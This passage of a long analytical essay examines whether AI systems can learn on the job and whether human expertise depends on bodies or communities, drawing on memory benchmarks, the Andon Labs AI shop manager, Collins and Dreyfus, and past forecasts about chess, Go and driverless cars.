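The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. He thought AI was worse at this in degree rather than in kind, because it learned less from each attempt and judged its own work less reliably. Poor self-judgement could do a lot of damage. If GPT-6 Astra had been learning on the job when it mistook the effect of its own low token limit for a discovery about other models, it would have learned the wrong lesson.

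Greenblatt also thought that something else was holding AI back in most useful tasks. In programming, for example, agents were often confused. METR's small comparison supports Patel's view more, because the models knew the tools but failed on the context.

Patel returned to the subject in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). He pointed out that AI companies were paying to train models in particular skills, such as using Excel, and argued that this would be pointless if models were soon going to learn on the job. But a company can train a model in Excel once and copy it millions of times, which is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. Employers also prefer to hire people who already know Excel, though most people could learn it at work. Patel's argument is stronger for knowledge that only one employer needs, because nobody will build a training course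 for it.

### How to give a model a memory

The simplest way to give a model the knowledge a job requires is to put everything relevant into its input. A model can learn a lot from what it has just read, without any change to its weights. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave five models a card game in which two of the four decks pay well at first but lose money over time. All five did better than the 120 people who played it. When Patel wrote essays with a model, its suggestions were bad at first but became good after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result.

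A model loses what it learned during a session when the session ends, unless someone saves the whole record and supplies it again. The record eventually becomes too long to fit in the input, and a long input can also distract the model. A journalist at Platformer, a technology newsletter, found that too much instruction or context confused the first AI agents she built to write columns, although a later agent wrote a pretty good one.

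To save space, the model or the software around it writes notes or a summary for the next session, much as a nurse does at the end of a shift. But the notes are written before anyone knows what will matter later. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an improvement the two had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

Retrieval software leaves a company's documents and messages where they are, searches them when someone asks a question, and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. This works well for an employee who knows that a rule exists and wants the exact wording, but badly if nobody wrote the rule down, if three versions of it disagree, or if the model fails to search when it should. METR's agents could read the instructions for unfamiliar software, but they typically began by guessing how it worked and opened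 the instructions only after an error.

Retraining changes the weights, so it is the closest of these methods to what happens in a person's brain. The developer collects records of what happened at work and trains the model on them, perhaps every night. In principle, this could teach the model things that nobody can put into notes. The main problem is catastrophic forgetting, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights, so adjusting them to fit new material can damage what it learned earlier.

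### Learning a game by playing it

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of memory on 20 text games they wrote, with rules that no model could have read about. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard does not. Agents played each game five or ten times, and their weights never changed. The table gives their improvement, which is the average score in the last two or three plays minus the average in the first two or three, with scores adjusted to a common scale.

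| What the agent keeps between plays | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.3 | −5.1 |
| The complete record | +16.9 | +11.4 |
| Lessons it writes after each play | +14.8 | +11.6 |
| A bank of reusable lessons | +8.3 | +12.3 |
| Instructions that software rewrites after each play | +1.8 | +9.4 |
| Procedures from successful plays only | +4.8 | +0.7 |

Agents without a memory did not improve reliably. Those that kept only their successes improved very little, probably because failures reveal much about the hidden rules. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did best with the complete record, while Claude Opus 5 did no better with it than with written lessons.

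Drawing lessons too early can do harm. In a game about making gems, one combination failed, and the agent's instructions then ruled out many others, including one that would have worked. An agent with the full record could have seen how little evidence there was for ruling them out.

Claude Opus 5 improved most, by 27.1 points, when it ran inside Claude Code and could decide when to review earlier plays or run a calculation. Its best scores averaged 81.8, compared with 84.3 for the best student at each game. This comparison favours the students, because the researchers picked the best of 21 to 30 people for each game. Across all their plays, those same students averaged 53.5 and the agent averaged 62.3.

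The students recovered from setbacks better than the agents. After a bad play, the students set a new personal best 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents, which tended to repeat whatever had worked before. Some models also learned more slowly when the characters or layout changed but the rules stayed the same. When the third item on one menu had worked, weaker agents sometimes chose the third item on a different menu, much like a routine expert whose task has changed.

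### Learning a job

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to six months in an office than ten plays of a text game are. It has 120 tasks that professionals in 89 roles wrote from their own work. Each task has five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an engineer works out which bug fixes an old computer chip design needs, then tests them, adapts them, gets them through a security review and writes to customers about the remaining faults.

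The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the assignments, and in 23.3% of the tasks it completed all five of them. It could keep notes throughout, and after a failure it got one hint about what was wrong and another try. Across the 17 combinations of model and software, the hint and second try raised the completion rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

These scores depend heavily on how hard the work is and are a much weaker measure of learning. An assignment counts as passed only if every item on its checklist is right, and failing one ends the task, so the later assignments count as failures too. Suppose an agent learns nothing and has the same chance *p* of passing each assignment it reaches. It finishes all five with probability *p*⁵, which is 23.3% if *p* is about 0.75, and it passes (*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + *p*⁴ + *p*⁵)/5 of all assignments, or about 45%. The real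 agent passed 47.7%, much like an agent that never improves. It may still have learned something, because the later assignments are harder. The exam can also start an agent halfway through a task with the earlier files supplied. Comparing that agent with one that had done the earlier work itself would show how much the experience helped.

In other experiments, experience helped only a little, and not always. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent without memory succeeded on 6.4% of its attempts at tasks that required knowledge it lacked. Remembering its own experience raised this to about 10%, and instruction raised it to about 17%. People in the experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed also learned more from explanations than from outcomes. *XferAgent* (2026) tested a system for sharing experience between agents, which did better than no memory. But every rival memory system did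 worse than no memory when one of the two models used it on a set of research questions.

An agent with fixed weights cannot lose its older skills, although bad notes can stop it from using them. Retraining is riskier. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a small open model, Qwen3, on invented facts one at a time. After 20 facts, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier ones if each round of training repeated the same statements, and 46% if each round used varied examples. The forgotten facts still affected the probabilities the model gave to possible answers, so the training had made them hard to retrieve but had not erased them.

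Remembering 46% is a big improvement on 1%, but an employee who forgot more than half of 20 facts would soon lose their job. Mixing old examples into the new training also reduces forgetting, as does training only a small set of added weights. But *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that larger models forget more, so scale alone may not solve the problem.

Patel predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies would probably release a partial form of continual learning in 2026, and that humanlike continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. The experiments fit this fairly well. Agents with notes improve over a handful of attempts, but none of these studies shows a model that kept improving at a job for months.

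### Unfamiliar environments

Learning within a single session has improved much faster. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of small visual environments that come without instructions. The player has to work out both the rules and the goal by trial and error. People could solve all of the environments, while the best AI models scored under 1%.

By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The gap seen in March therefore proved not to be durable.

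The 30-point difference between the setups also shows that a model's score depends heavily on the software around it. In Learn2Play Bench, switching GPT-5.6 Sol from a general-purpose agent program to OpenAI's own raised its average best score from 57.0 to 74.3. Some of what looks like an inability to learn therefore comes from how the software stores and presents what the model has seen.

ARC-AGI-3 is still an easier place to learn than an office. Everything that matters is on the screen, and the environment responds to each action at once, whereas a new employee may offend a colleague and not find out for months. The test also ends before the agent has to remember anything for long.

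### The shop manager who lost the handbook

Andon Labs, an AI research company, ran a much longer test. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and put an AI agent called Luna in charge with $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna watched the shop through security cameras and communicated by email and telephone.

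Luna wrote an employee handbook that called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. At that rate, the worker would have reached the limit after about four shifts, but by then the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, as The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) puts it. Luna gave informal warnings and extra training for months. In August, Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the rules, and Luna then recommended firing the worker. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, said a human manager would have done it much sooner.

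The handbook still existed, and Luna found it as soon as someone said to look. The weakness of retrieval is that something has to prompt the search. A human manager might also forget the exact wording of a rule, but would probably remember having written one, and seeing the same person arrive late again would bring it to mind.

Luna was lenient as well as forgetful, and it also lacked information. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026) explains that after rereading the handbook, Luna advised only a formal warning. A member of Andon Labs' staff then added that the worker had already received several warnings in person, which nobody had entered into Luna's records. The staff member also asked whether the worker was really the right fit, which Andon Labs itself called a leading question.

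This is one incident in one shop, and most of the details come from the company that ran it. Reports disagree about which Claude model Luna was using. When Andon Labs replayed the situation with other models, the most advanced ones reached the same decision and weaker ones hesitated more. The replay tested the models' judgement once they had the facts, but not whether they would have remembered the handbook for four months. By December Luna was running on Claude Fable 5.2, according to a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026). The shop's records from before and after the change could show whether a better model also has a better memory, if Andon Labs publishes them.

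### A missing method or missing access?

For a fact about a workplace to help an AI system, someone has to record it and the company has to let the system see the record. The system then has to find the fact at the right moment and apply it correctly. Suppose each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently. The system will use 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the facts it needs. Perfect learning would raise this to only 64%, because it fixes just the last two steps, and perfect recording and access would have the same effect by fixing just the first two.

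People who say that AI can't learn on the job often confuse these problems. An AI assistant may lack information about why a client is angry because it didn't retain the client's complaint, or because the client complained over lunch and the assistant never had access to the conversation. New employees get this kind of information by sitting in meetings, overhearing calls and asking colleagues, and most AI systems can do little of that. Improving access depends on what companies choose to record and share, and some will refuse because of privacy concerns or because they don't trust the system.

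Access alone is not enough, since Claude Fable 5.1 made a cluttered graphic even after Epoch AI gave it many examples of Epoch's graphics. Employers could measure lack of access and failure to learn separately by hiring a skilled contractor to work remotely for six months with the same records and messages as an AI agent. If the contractor improved much more than the agent, the agent would need a better way to learn. If neither improved much, both would need better access.

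On present evidence, much of the gap looks temporary. Models already learn quickly within a session, and better software should help them keep records and check them at the right time. In Luna's case, a monthly reminder to reread the handbook would have helped a lot. This should be enough for a lot of office work in which the important facts can be written down.

AI may continue to lag in the many small adjustments that a person makes over months and could not write down, as in Patel's saxophone example. A model can't store them in notes, and retraining can't yet add them without damaging what it already knows. More training of the present kind may not fix this, so a new method is probably needed, though it might not take long to develop. An author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, replied to Patel that faster research would bring such a method sooner, and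 gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as people by the end of 2028.

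## Does expertise need a body and a place in a community?

If professional skill depends on having a body or belonging to a community, a better way of storing what a model learns would not be enough to close the gap. People who think it does make the strongest case that the gap will last. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, argued that skill depends on having a body and caring about the result. Collins thinks the body matters much less than living among people who share the skill.

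### From rules to a feel for the situation

The Dreyfus brothers first described five stages of skill in a 1980 report, *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities*. Stuart Dreyfus's *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (2004) summarises a later version, with driving as one of its examples.

| Stage | What the learner relies on | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Rules about features that anyone can recognise | Shifts to second gear when the speedometer reads 10 |
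| Advanced beginner | Also cues learned from examples | Shifts up when the engine sounds as if it is racing |
| Competent | A chosen plan, which settles what to ignore | Attends to speed on an exit curve, then works out whether to brake |
| Proficient | An immediate sense of what matters | Feels that the car is going too fast, then decides how to slow down |
| Expert | An immediate sense of what matters and what to do | Eases off and brakes without deciding to |

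The important change comes at the third stage, when the learner recognises more than anyone could attend to. No teacher can list every type of situation, so the learner has to choose a plan without knowing whether it will work. A competent driver who skids therefore feels responsible and can't blame the rules as a novice could. Dreyfus thinks the elation and remorse that follow such choices gradually replace the rules with a feel for situations. He cites Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, which found that those who avoided emotional involvement stopped improving and eventually burned out. If he is right, a computer cannot become an expert in the same way, because it doesn't care whether it succeeds.

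To test how much experts rely on calculation, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had an international chess master, Julio Kaplan, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read to him at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The test involved only one player, but the result fits other evidence that strong players recognise good moves quickly.

Caring about their results may be how people become experts, but that does not show it is the only way. Google DeepMind's chess network reached grandmaster level without any elation or remorse. Dreyfus also says that learners should replay their mistakes without analysing them, but Ericsson thought a good teacher should diagnose each error, and most people would want that in a surgeon's training.

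### Does intelligence need a body?

Hubert Dreyfus had already made a broader argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He wrote that people perceive a whole before its parts. A haze on an apple looks like dust if you think the apple is wax, but like moisture if you think it is fresh. If you reach for water and get milk by mistake, the first sip tastes like neither. Dreyfus thought such expectations come from having a body that moves and handles things, and that a computer could not have them because it had to build every whole out of separately defined parts.

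Dreyfus's most striking example was speech. People hear the same sound as a different vowel or consonant depending on the meaning they expect. He wrote that nobody knew how to begin making a machine that could transcribe speech, and he thought further progress unlikely. Phones now do this well. Their neural networks learn from recordings how the surrounding words change what a sound is likely to be, without anyone stating the rules. Dreyfus was right that rules would not be enough, but machines can use this kind of context without a body.

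*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) uses his point about rules to argue for AI. Its example is Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese story whose skill lies in the angle of his wrist and the force of his blade. Writing rules for every cut would fail, but robots have made progress on similar problems by imitating people and by trial and error.

Dreyfus had a better argument by 2007, when he wrote in *Philosophical Psychology* about machines that learn. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, past results and jockey. If they hear that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner, they see at once that this could matter too. Since almost anything could matter, a machine cannot check everything. Dreyfus thought people notice what is relevant because things matter to them, given their needs, bodies and culture. A machine would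 therefore need a detailed model of a body and motives like ours, and he saw no chance of anyone building one. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) similarly objects that language models calculate what is relevant without caring about it.

AI does have trouble with relevance. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents a biology laboratory's real records up to the point of a decision and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and a one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the knowledge to choose better but had not seen which part of it mattered.

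Dreyfus would expect this failure, but it is weak evidence that having a body would prevent it. The test had only 20 tasks, and a laboratory's own choice is not always the best one. People have bodies and still fail in this way, as the Minnesota heart cases showed.

### What the photocopier technicians knew

Collins agrees with Dreyfus about rules but not about bodies. He thinks somatic knowledge stays tacit only because human brains and muscles are slow. On an asteroid with almost no gravity, a bicycle would fall so slowly that the rider could stay up by working through Polanyi's formula, as a fast enough robot might on Earth. But Collins thinks people can learn to cycle in traffic only by taking part in a society, because drivers' expectations of cyclists vary by place and change over time.

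The anthropologist Julian Orr found a well-known example of knowledge held by a group when he studied Xerox's photocopier technicians in the 1980s. They ate together whenever they could and told each other stories about difficult repairs. In *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, Brand explains one of these stories, about a new circuit board. When a part called a dicorotron shorted, the old board burned out. The new board survived, but the machine shut down and displayed the code E053, for a blown circuit breaker. The manual's list of parts to replace for that code did not include the dicorotron.

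The technician telling the story had spent four hours on the fault with a colleague. They found it only because they kept running the machine until it failed, and eventually a second code, F066, appeared next to the first. F066 pointed directly to the dicorotron, but it appeared so rarely that it looked like a mistake. Anyone who had heard the story would know to wait for F066.

Xerox's researchers spent several years building an expert system to help technicians diagnose faults. Technicians who saw it in 1991 called it ingenious but not much use, because it covered only the common faults that everyone could already fix. The researchers then built Eureka, a database of tips that technicians wrote and other technicians checked. In a French trial, 40 technicians used an early version and 40 similar ones did not. After two months, the group with Eureka spent about 10% less on parts and about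 10% less time on repairs.

Eureka makes the technicians a weaker example of collective knowledge than they first seem. The dicorotron story was relational knowledge in Collins's sense, because a technician could tell it in a paragraph. A language model trained on the manual would probably have identified the wrong parts as faulty, but one that could search Eureka would probably have found the right part.

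The database still depended on the group. Technicians discovered the new faults, and experienced colleagues decided which tips to believe. Collins and Thorne argue that science works the same way. By the time people write down what they had left unsaid, they have learned new things that they haven't yet written down. A model could therefore catch up on each fault eventually but always be behind on the latest ones.

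### Can a model learn a community's knowledge from text?

In his 2018 book *Artifictional Intelligence*, Collins argued that no computer would be fluent in a human language and pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, unless it was fully part of human society. Baum's 2020 review, *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, described the book as an outsider's case that AI was not close to human thought. Language models have since become fluent without becoming part of human society.

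Collins responded in 2024 that neural networks come much closer to human socialisation than expert systems did, because they absorb the language that people use. But he argues that they start learning too late. A child first learns in a family, which calls the same thing by the same name every time, and Collins speculates that this is how children get the idea of truth. School and professional training come later. A language model skips the family and most of school, and takes in the whole internet at once with nobody to tell it whom to trust. He thinks that even a conscious baby who could read would form no stable picture of the world from the internet.

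His main evidence was that ChatGPT made things up. When he asked it who he was, it listed six books, one of which did not seem to exist and two of which had altered titles of other people's books. But some of the agents that wrote papers in early 2026 invented references far more often than others. Since none of them had a childhood, training must account for much of the problem. *More problems of large language models*, a follow-up to the 2024 paper, sorts the models' failures into 13 kinds and attributes them mainly to the sources of their information.

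Collins's career provides some of the best evidence that a model could learn a community's knowledge through language. He spent decades talking with gravitational-wave physicists without doing their physics. In a test reported in 2006, he and one of the physicists answered the same seven questions in writing, and nine other physicists in the field tried to identify the physicist from the answers. Seven could not decide, and the other two picked Collins. He concluded that people can master a field's language, and much of the understanding that goes with it, without practising the field. If so, a model would not need hands or a laboratory to acquire this kind of expertise, though it might need access to the community's conversations.

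Models now do well in easier versions of this test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to play a character. The judges picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Collins's test was harder because its judges were specialists trying to catch an outsider.

Collins and Thorne wrote a new version of the Monty Hall problem to try to show what models still lack. In it, the survivors of an apocalypse choose among boxes that hold a car and two goats. Normally a player should switch boxes, because switching gives a two-thirds chance of winning the car. In April 2025, all 20 models they tried recommended switching. All ten people who gave usable answers raised the possibility that a goat was now worth more than a car.

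The models' training data surely included the fact that survivors need food. The models probably matched the question to a famous puzzle and ignored the survivor's situation. Asking the same models which prize a survivor would want could settle this. If they chose the goat, they had the collective knowledge but failed to use it, which is a different problem from never having lived among people.

Collins and Thorne also write that language models fail as soon as they meet new kinds of questions that nobody has written about. This is too strong, since no text contained the proofs behind the mathematical results of late 2026. Their paper exempts fields with fixed procedures and almost no disagreement, which covers checking a proof but fits less well with inventing one. They are more convincing about judgements made before there is a proof to check, such as which of many odd ideas deserves a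 physicist's time.

They concede that a model could learn a community's understanding from its conversations, as Collins did. They think it would first need something like a general apprenticeship in physics, and they worry about whose speech it would learn from. This is still a large concession, since it implies that AI systems lack collective knowledge partly because nobody has given them access to those conversations. Many companies already let software transcribe their meetings.

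### What can AI do with its hands?

If Collins is right about somatic knowledge, robots should keep gaining manual skill. In July 2025, Ji Woong Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had carried out one phase of gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the duct and artery, without a surgeon's help. The robot had learned by imitating recordings of people operating it. It completed all 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders and corrected some of its own mistakes, though it was slower than an expert surgeon.

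The gallbladders came from dead pigs, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. A surgeon's experience matters most when dealing with such bleeding and movement. The result shows that a robot can learn delicate movements that nobody has put into rules, but it does not show that a robot can recover when an operation goes wrong.

Robots have also become less specialised. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Later that year, it let a newer model learn from its own attempts at making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled how much the robot got done in a given time and roughly halved its failures. Most adults can learn these jobs quickly, so the results are little evidence of whether a robot could do a plumber's work behind the wall of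 an old house. But the robots are improving with practice, as people do. The main obstacle is probably a lack of data, because people have written a great deal but recorded very little of what their hands feel.

In laboratory science, AI helps people more with thinking than with working with their hands. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps less in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models did better than those without on seven of eight benchmarks, all of which needed only a computer.

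Language models made no clear difference to novices' success in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. The trial therefore cannot separate the faults of particular models from any lack of tacit knowledge that no text could give the novices. Only nine people finished in total, so the trial could also have missed a real difference in either direction.

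### What AI cannot do, and what people will not let it do

People often say that AI can never replace a doctor's bedside manner. They may mean that a machine cannot do it well, which would be a gap in ability, or only that patients want a person.

Machines already do well at the part of bedside manner that can happen in writing. In a 2025 *Nature* study by Tao Tu and colleagues, Google's medical system AMIE and 20 primary-care doctors held text consultations with actors, using 159 patient scenarios. The actors, who did not know whether they were consulting AMIE or a doctor, rated AMIE higher on 25 of 26 measures of how the consultation went. The setting was unfamiliar to the doctors, who rarely treat strangers by text message, and it left out touch, tone of voice and years of acquaintance, which are also part of bedside manner.

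Patients may still refuse a system that works well. Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge (2019) offered students a free assessment of their stress. Of the students told that a doctor would do it, 40% signed up, compared with 26% of those told that a computer would, even though the doctor and the computer were said to have the same accuracy record. Their other experiments suggested that people expect a machine to overlook what is unusual about them.

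Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) showed more than 6,000 people supportive messages written by AI, and people found the same messages less empathic when they thought AI had written them. Better writing cannot fix this, because frightened patients are comforted partly by knowing that another person has chosen to spend time with them. But people sometimes prefer a machine. Gale Lucas and colleagues found in 2014 that people told a virtual interviewer more when they believed no human was controlling it.

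Responsibility is a harder limit. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that only the human side of a conversation with a language model can be accountable for it, and that this follows from what it means to take part in a language, so better technology would not change it. Even if that is true, someone else can answer for what the model does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

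The need for a responsible human therefore limits how organisations use AI, but it does not show that AI lacks any skill. The limit can also change. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for many common drugs, with doctors reviewing the first 250 in each class. Training can penalise a system for careless work, but injured patients will still need someone they can hold legally responsible.

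Refusing an AI permission to do a job can also leave it less skilled at that job. A surgical robot cannot learn to handle bleeding in living patients until hospitals let it operate on them, and hospitals will not do that until it can handle bleeding. Human trainees get around this by operating under supervision, with a little more independence each year. Robots could do the same, but their developers would have to find patients who consent.

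### What would refute the argument?

The claim about communities is fairly easy to test. A group of physicists could give an AI system access to its meetings, messages and corridor conversations for a year, starting on the same day as a new doctoral student. Both would then judge which new papers were worth reading, and the group would check several years later which had held up. Specialists could also question both about unpublished discussions, as in the test Collins passed. If the system did as well as the student, that would suggest it had previously lacked access rather than a human life. If it did much worse despite the same access, that would be the best evidence yet for Collins's view.

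To test Dreyfus's claim about relevance, researchers would need cases where the decisive fact looks like gossip, such as the jockey's quarrel, and no instruction mentions it. Professionals and AI systems would get the same records, with no hints. If a system with no body noticed these facts as often as the professionals did, in fields where it had not practised, that would refute his claim. The test for manual skill would be whether a robot could finish operations on living patients when something unexpected happens, with no more complications than experienced surgeons have.

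Evidence against the preference for a human would have to come from patients and clients who choose the machine when they know which one it is and can afford either, because tests of skill don't measure preference.

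## How have earlier forecasts of a lasting human advantage fared?

Nobody has yet tested Collins's view by giving an AI system a year of informal conversations with physicists. But people have predicted for sixty years that machines would continue to lack some human skill, and many of those predictions are old enough to check.

Four well-known forecasts of a lasting human advantage come from Hubert Dreyfus, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, and the economist David Autor. A forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton failed in the opposite direction, by overestimating AI.

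| Forecast | Year | Reason offered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus: programs that count through moves will stay weak at chess | 1965 | Strong players see at once which part of the board matters | A program beat Dreyfus in 1967 and the world champion in 1997 |
| Hut: a computer may need a hundred years to beat people at Go | 1997 | There are too many moves to search, and good players use intuition | A program beat a leading professional in 2016 |
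| Levy and Murnane: computers will struggle to turn left across traffic | 2004 | Nobody can write down the rules a driver follows | Driverless taxis have carried the public since 2020, but still have trouble at roadworks |
| Autor: work that needs judgement and flexibility will stay human | 2014 | People follow rules they cannot state | AI now does many of the tasks, but total employment has held up |
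| Hinton: AI will beat radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | 2016 | Neural networks learn to read images from examples | AI helps to read scans, and hospitals employ more radiologists |

The list probably makes forecasts of a human advantage look worse than they are, because people like retelling the failures more than the successes. For example, anyone who predicted in 2004 that no robot would be repairing pipes in old houses by 2026 was right.

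### Chess and Go

In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Dreyfus wrote, fairly, that no program could yet play even amateur chess. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took almost thirty years longer. Dreyfus later said he had only described the programs of the time and had never ruled out a computer champion.

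IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus was right that such a program does not zero in on the important part of the board as a grandmaster does, but Deep Blue did not need that ability to win.

The human advantage seemed much safer in Go than in chess. A typical position has about 35 legal moves in chess and 250 in Go, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Two months after Deep Blue's victory, Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go.

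It took 19 years for a machine to beat one of the world's best Go players. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. It had learned to pick out a few promising moves, first from about 30 million positions in strong players' games and then from playing against itself, and it searched only from those moves. Hut was right that search alone would not be enough, but he did not expect a machine to learn something like intuition.

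Go programs turned out to have a strange weakness, however. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, which plays better than any human, and found that KataGo badly misevaluates groups of stones that form a ring. Most good human players would have seen the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the attack and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top program. KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, but researchers then found new versions of the attack that still worked.

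### The left turn

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Levy and Murnane described a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic and wrote that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind the driver's behaviour. The forecast looked sensible at the time. In March 2004, the US military's research agency held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, with no traffic, and the best vehicle covered about 7 miles of the 142-mile course.

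Waymo's cars now routinely turn left across traffic, though nobody has still discovered the rules for doing so. The company, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses detailed maps, sensors and neural networks that learn from recorded and simulated driving.

They also crash much less than people do. Waymo compared 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026, with human drivers' record over the same distance in the same cities. Its cars had 841 fewer crashes that injured someone, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, but this figure is less certain because it implies only about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

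The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, reached a similar result, which is useful because a company might choose a flattering comparison. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. Waymo's rate for all crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower overall. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

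Both comparisons are with human drivers in general, including teenagers, drunk drivers and people falling asleep. Outperforming them greatly benefits public safety, but it is easier than outperforming a taxi driver with twenty years of experience.

In November 2026, Waymo's cars mishandled freeway blockages that most drivers handle easily. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of them drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the problem "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, for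 the second time that year. The changes it had made after similar incidents in May had not solved the problem.

### Better on the routine, worse on the unusual?

The closure fits a popular view that AI is better than people at routine work and worse at anything unusual. Autor saw this weakness in 2014, when he compared Google's early self-driving car to a train on invisible tracks because it relied on maps engineers had prepared and needed a person to take over at an unexpected detour.

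Waymo's crash record does not rule this description out. Suppose that 1% of miles are driven in unusual conditions, and that people crash ten times as often per mile in those conditions as on ordinary roads. If their rate on ordinary roads is 1, their average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09. A driverless car that crashes a tenth as often as people on ordinary roads, and equally often in unusual conditions, averages 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.199, which is 82% lower. If it crashed twice as often as people in unusual conditions, its average would still be 73% lower.

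Expertise research predicts that people, like AI systems, will do worse on unfamiliar cases. The fire chiefs at the burning oil tank did not know what to do despite decades of experience. Human drivers also have trouble at roadworks, where crashes kill about 900 people a year in the United States. We cannot say how much worse Waymo's cars are without knowing how often people drive into closed lanes.

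The description also fails in medicine. MAI-DxO's lead over physicians was 14 percentage points larger on the difficult journal cases than on more typical emergencies. A rare disease is less unusual for a language model than for a physician who has never seen a patient with it, because journals have described it in detail.

Roadworks are nearly the opposite. They are common, but each crew sets out its cones differently, and the lane markings and map, which are usually reliable, become misleading. Most people cope because they know what the cones are for. The ring of stones in Go and the altered Monty Hall problem also resemble something familiar but need a different response. A better prediction is therefore that AI will lag where the usual cues mislead and few records show what to do instead, whether or not the situation is rare.

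Such mistakes are also more likely to recur across cars than across human drivers. Three cars entered the same closure, probably because they run the same software. If Waymo can find a correction that works, though, it can reach every car at once.

### Polanyi's paradox and jobs

Autor coined the term "Polanyi's paradox" for the problem that people cannot program a computer to follow rules they cannot state. In 2014 he used it to argue that commentators were exaggerating the threat to jobs. He thought computers would take over routine work with clear rules and make people's judgement and flexibility more valuable.

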